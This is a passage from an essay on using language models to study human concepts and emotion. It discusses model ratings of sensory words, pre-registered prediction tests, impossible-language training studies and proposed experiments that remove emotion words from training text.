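The models' ratings are not reports of experience either. When Xu and colleagues asked how much "you" experience a word through the senses or movement, the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" do instead. A model can answer that question from what people have written, or even from published ratings of the same words. Against a second set of human norms, the models' valence ratings mostly held up, but Gemini's correlation for arousal fell from 0.66 to 0.15.

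In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) argue that language models can help researchers separate what people learn from language from what they learn through the senses and movement. The method has to allow for Ong's asymmetry. If a text-only model cannot predict how people rate "velvet" for touch, people may need to touch velvet to know it, or a better model might find the information in the same text. Even a correct prediction would not show that people use language in the same way. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a model such as GPT-3 learns from as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years. They therefore call language models "how-possibly" models of human cognition, which show one way that knowledge could arise.

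### Tests that would tell researchers more

Many comparisons use human ratings that existed before the model did. Researchers can instead use a model to make predictions about people and publish them before collecting human data. In the experiment on confused stories, they could calculate how similar the stories are in a model's activations, then repeat the calculation after removing the direction for blame. They would use each set of similarities to predict how often people confuse each pair of stories. They would also need predictions from simple word counts and from human ratings of the stories. If word counts predicted the errors equally well, the model's activations would have added nothing.

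Cuskley and colleagues say that for research with language models to be useful, researchers must have a testable framework that applies to both people and models before they run the experiment. This procedure would meet that condition. A successful prediction would support a theory that includes blame over one that relies only on valence and arousal, because the two theories predicted different errors. It would not prove that people and the model work in the same way.

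Researchers can also change a model's training data. Linguists already do this by training models on "impossible" languages, artificial ones that, as far as anyone knows, people could not learn. If models learned these as easily as real languages, they would lack a limit that people have. The results so far conflict. *Anything Goes?* (2025) describes earlier experiments with English and Japanese in which models distinguished possible languages from impossible ones, while *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* reports that models fail to do so. *Mission* (2024), another study of impossible languages, warns against making direct claims about human learning from such experiments.

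An equivalent experiment on emotion could train four small models on versions of the same text:

- **Complete text.**
- **No emotion words.** The researchers remove every sentence that contains a word such as "anger" or "afraid".
- **No bodily sensations.** They remove every sentence that describes a pounding heart, a tight chest or something similar.
- **Random removal.** They remove the same number of sentences at random, to show how much the loss of text matters by itself.

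If emotion words lead people to group varied cases into one category, as constructionists think, a model trained on text without those words should still separate pleasant from unpleasant situations but have more trouble separating anger from fear. If it did as well as a model trained on text with random removals, descriptions of causes and consequences would be enough to teach those categories. Training on about as much text as a child hears would make the result more relevant to people, but it would still show only what such text can teach. To learn whether children depend on emotion words in the same way, researchers would have to follow children who hear many of these words and children who hear few, and check whether the same categories develop later in the second group.

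The most useful experiments would test cases where theories of human emotion disagree. Ekman's theory gives little reason to expect speakers of different languages to sort faces expressing basic emotions differently, whereas constructionists expect the sorting to reflect the emotion concepts people have learned. Researchers could train a separate model on each of two languages and use the distances between its emotion words to predict which faces speakers of that language will group together. There may be too little written Herero to train such a model, but many other pairs of languages would work.

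If each model predicted its own speakers' piles better than the other speakers', the result would favour the constructionists. It would also be harder to dismiss as two records of the same talk about emotion, because the participants would sort photographs, not words. Culture could still explain the difference, since people who share a language usually share customs too. Testing bilingual people in each of their languages, on different days, would help to separate the effects of language and culture.
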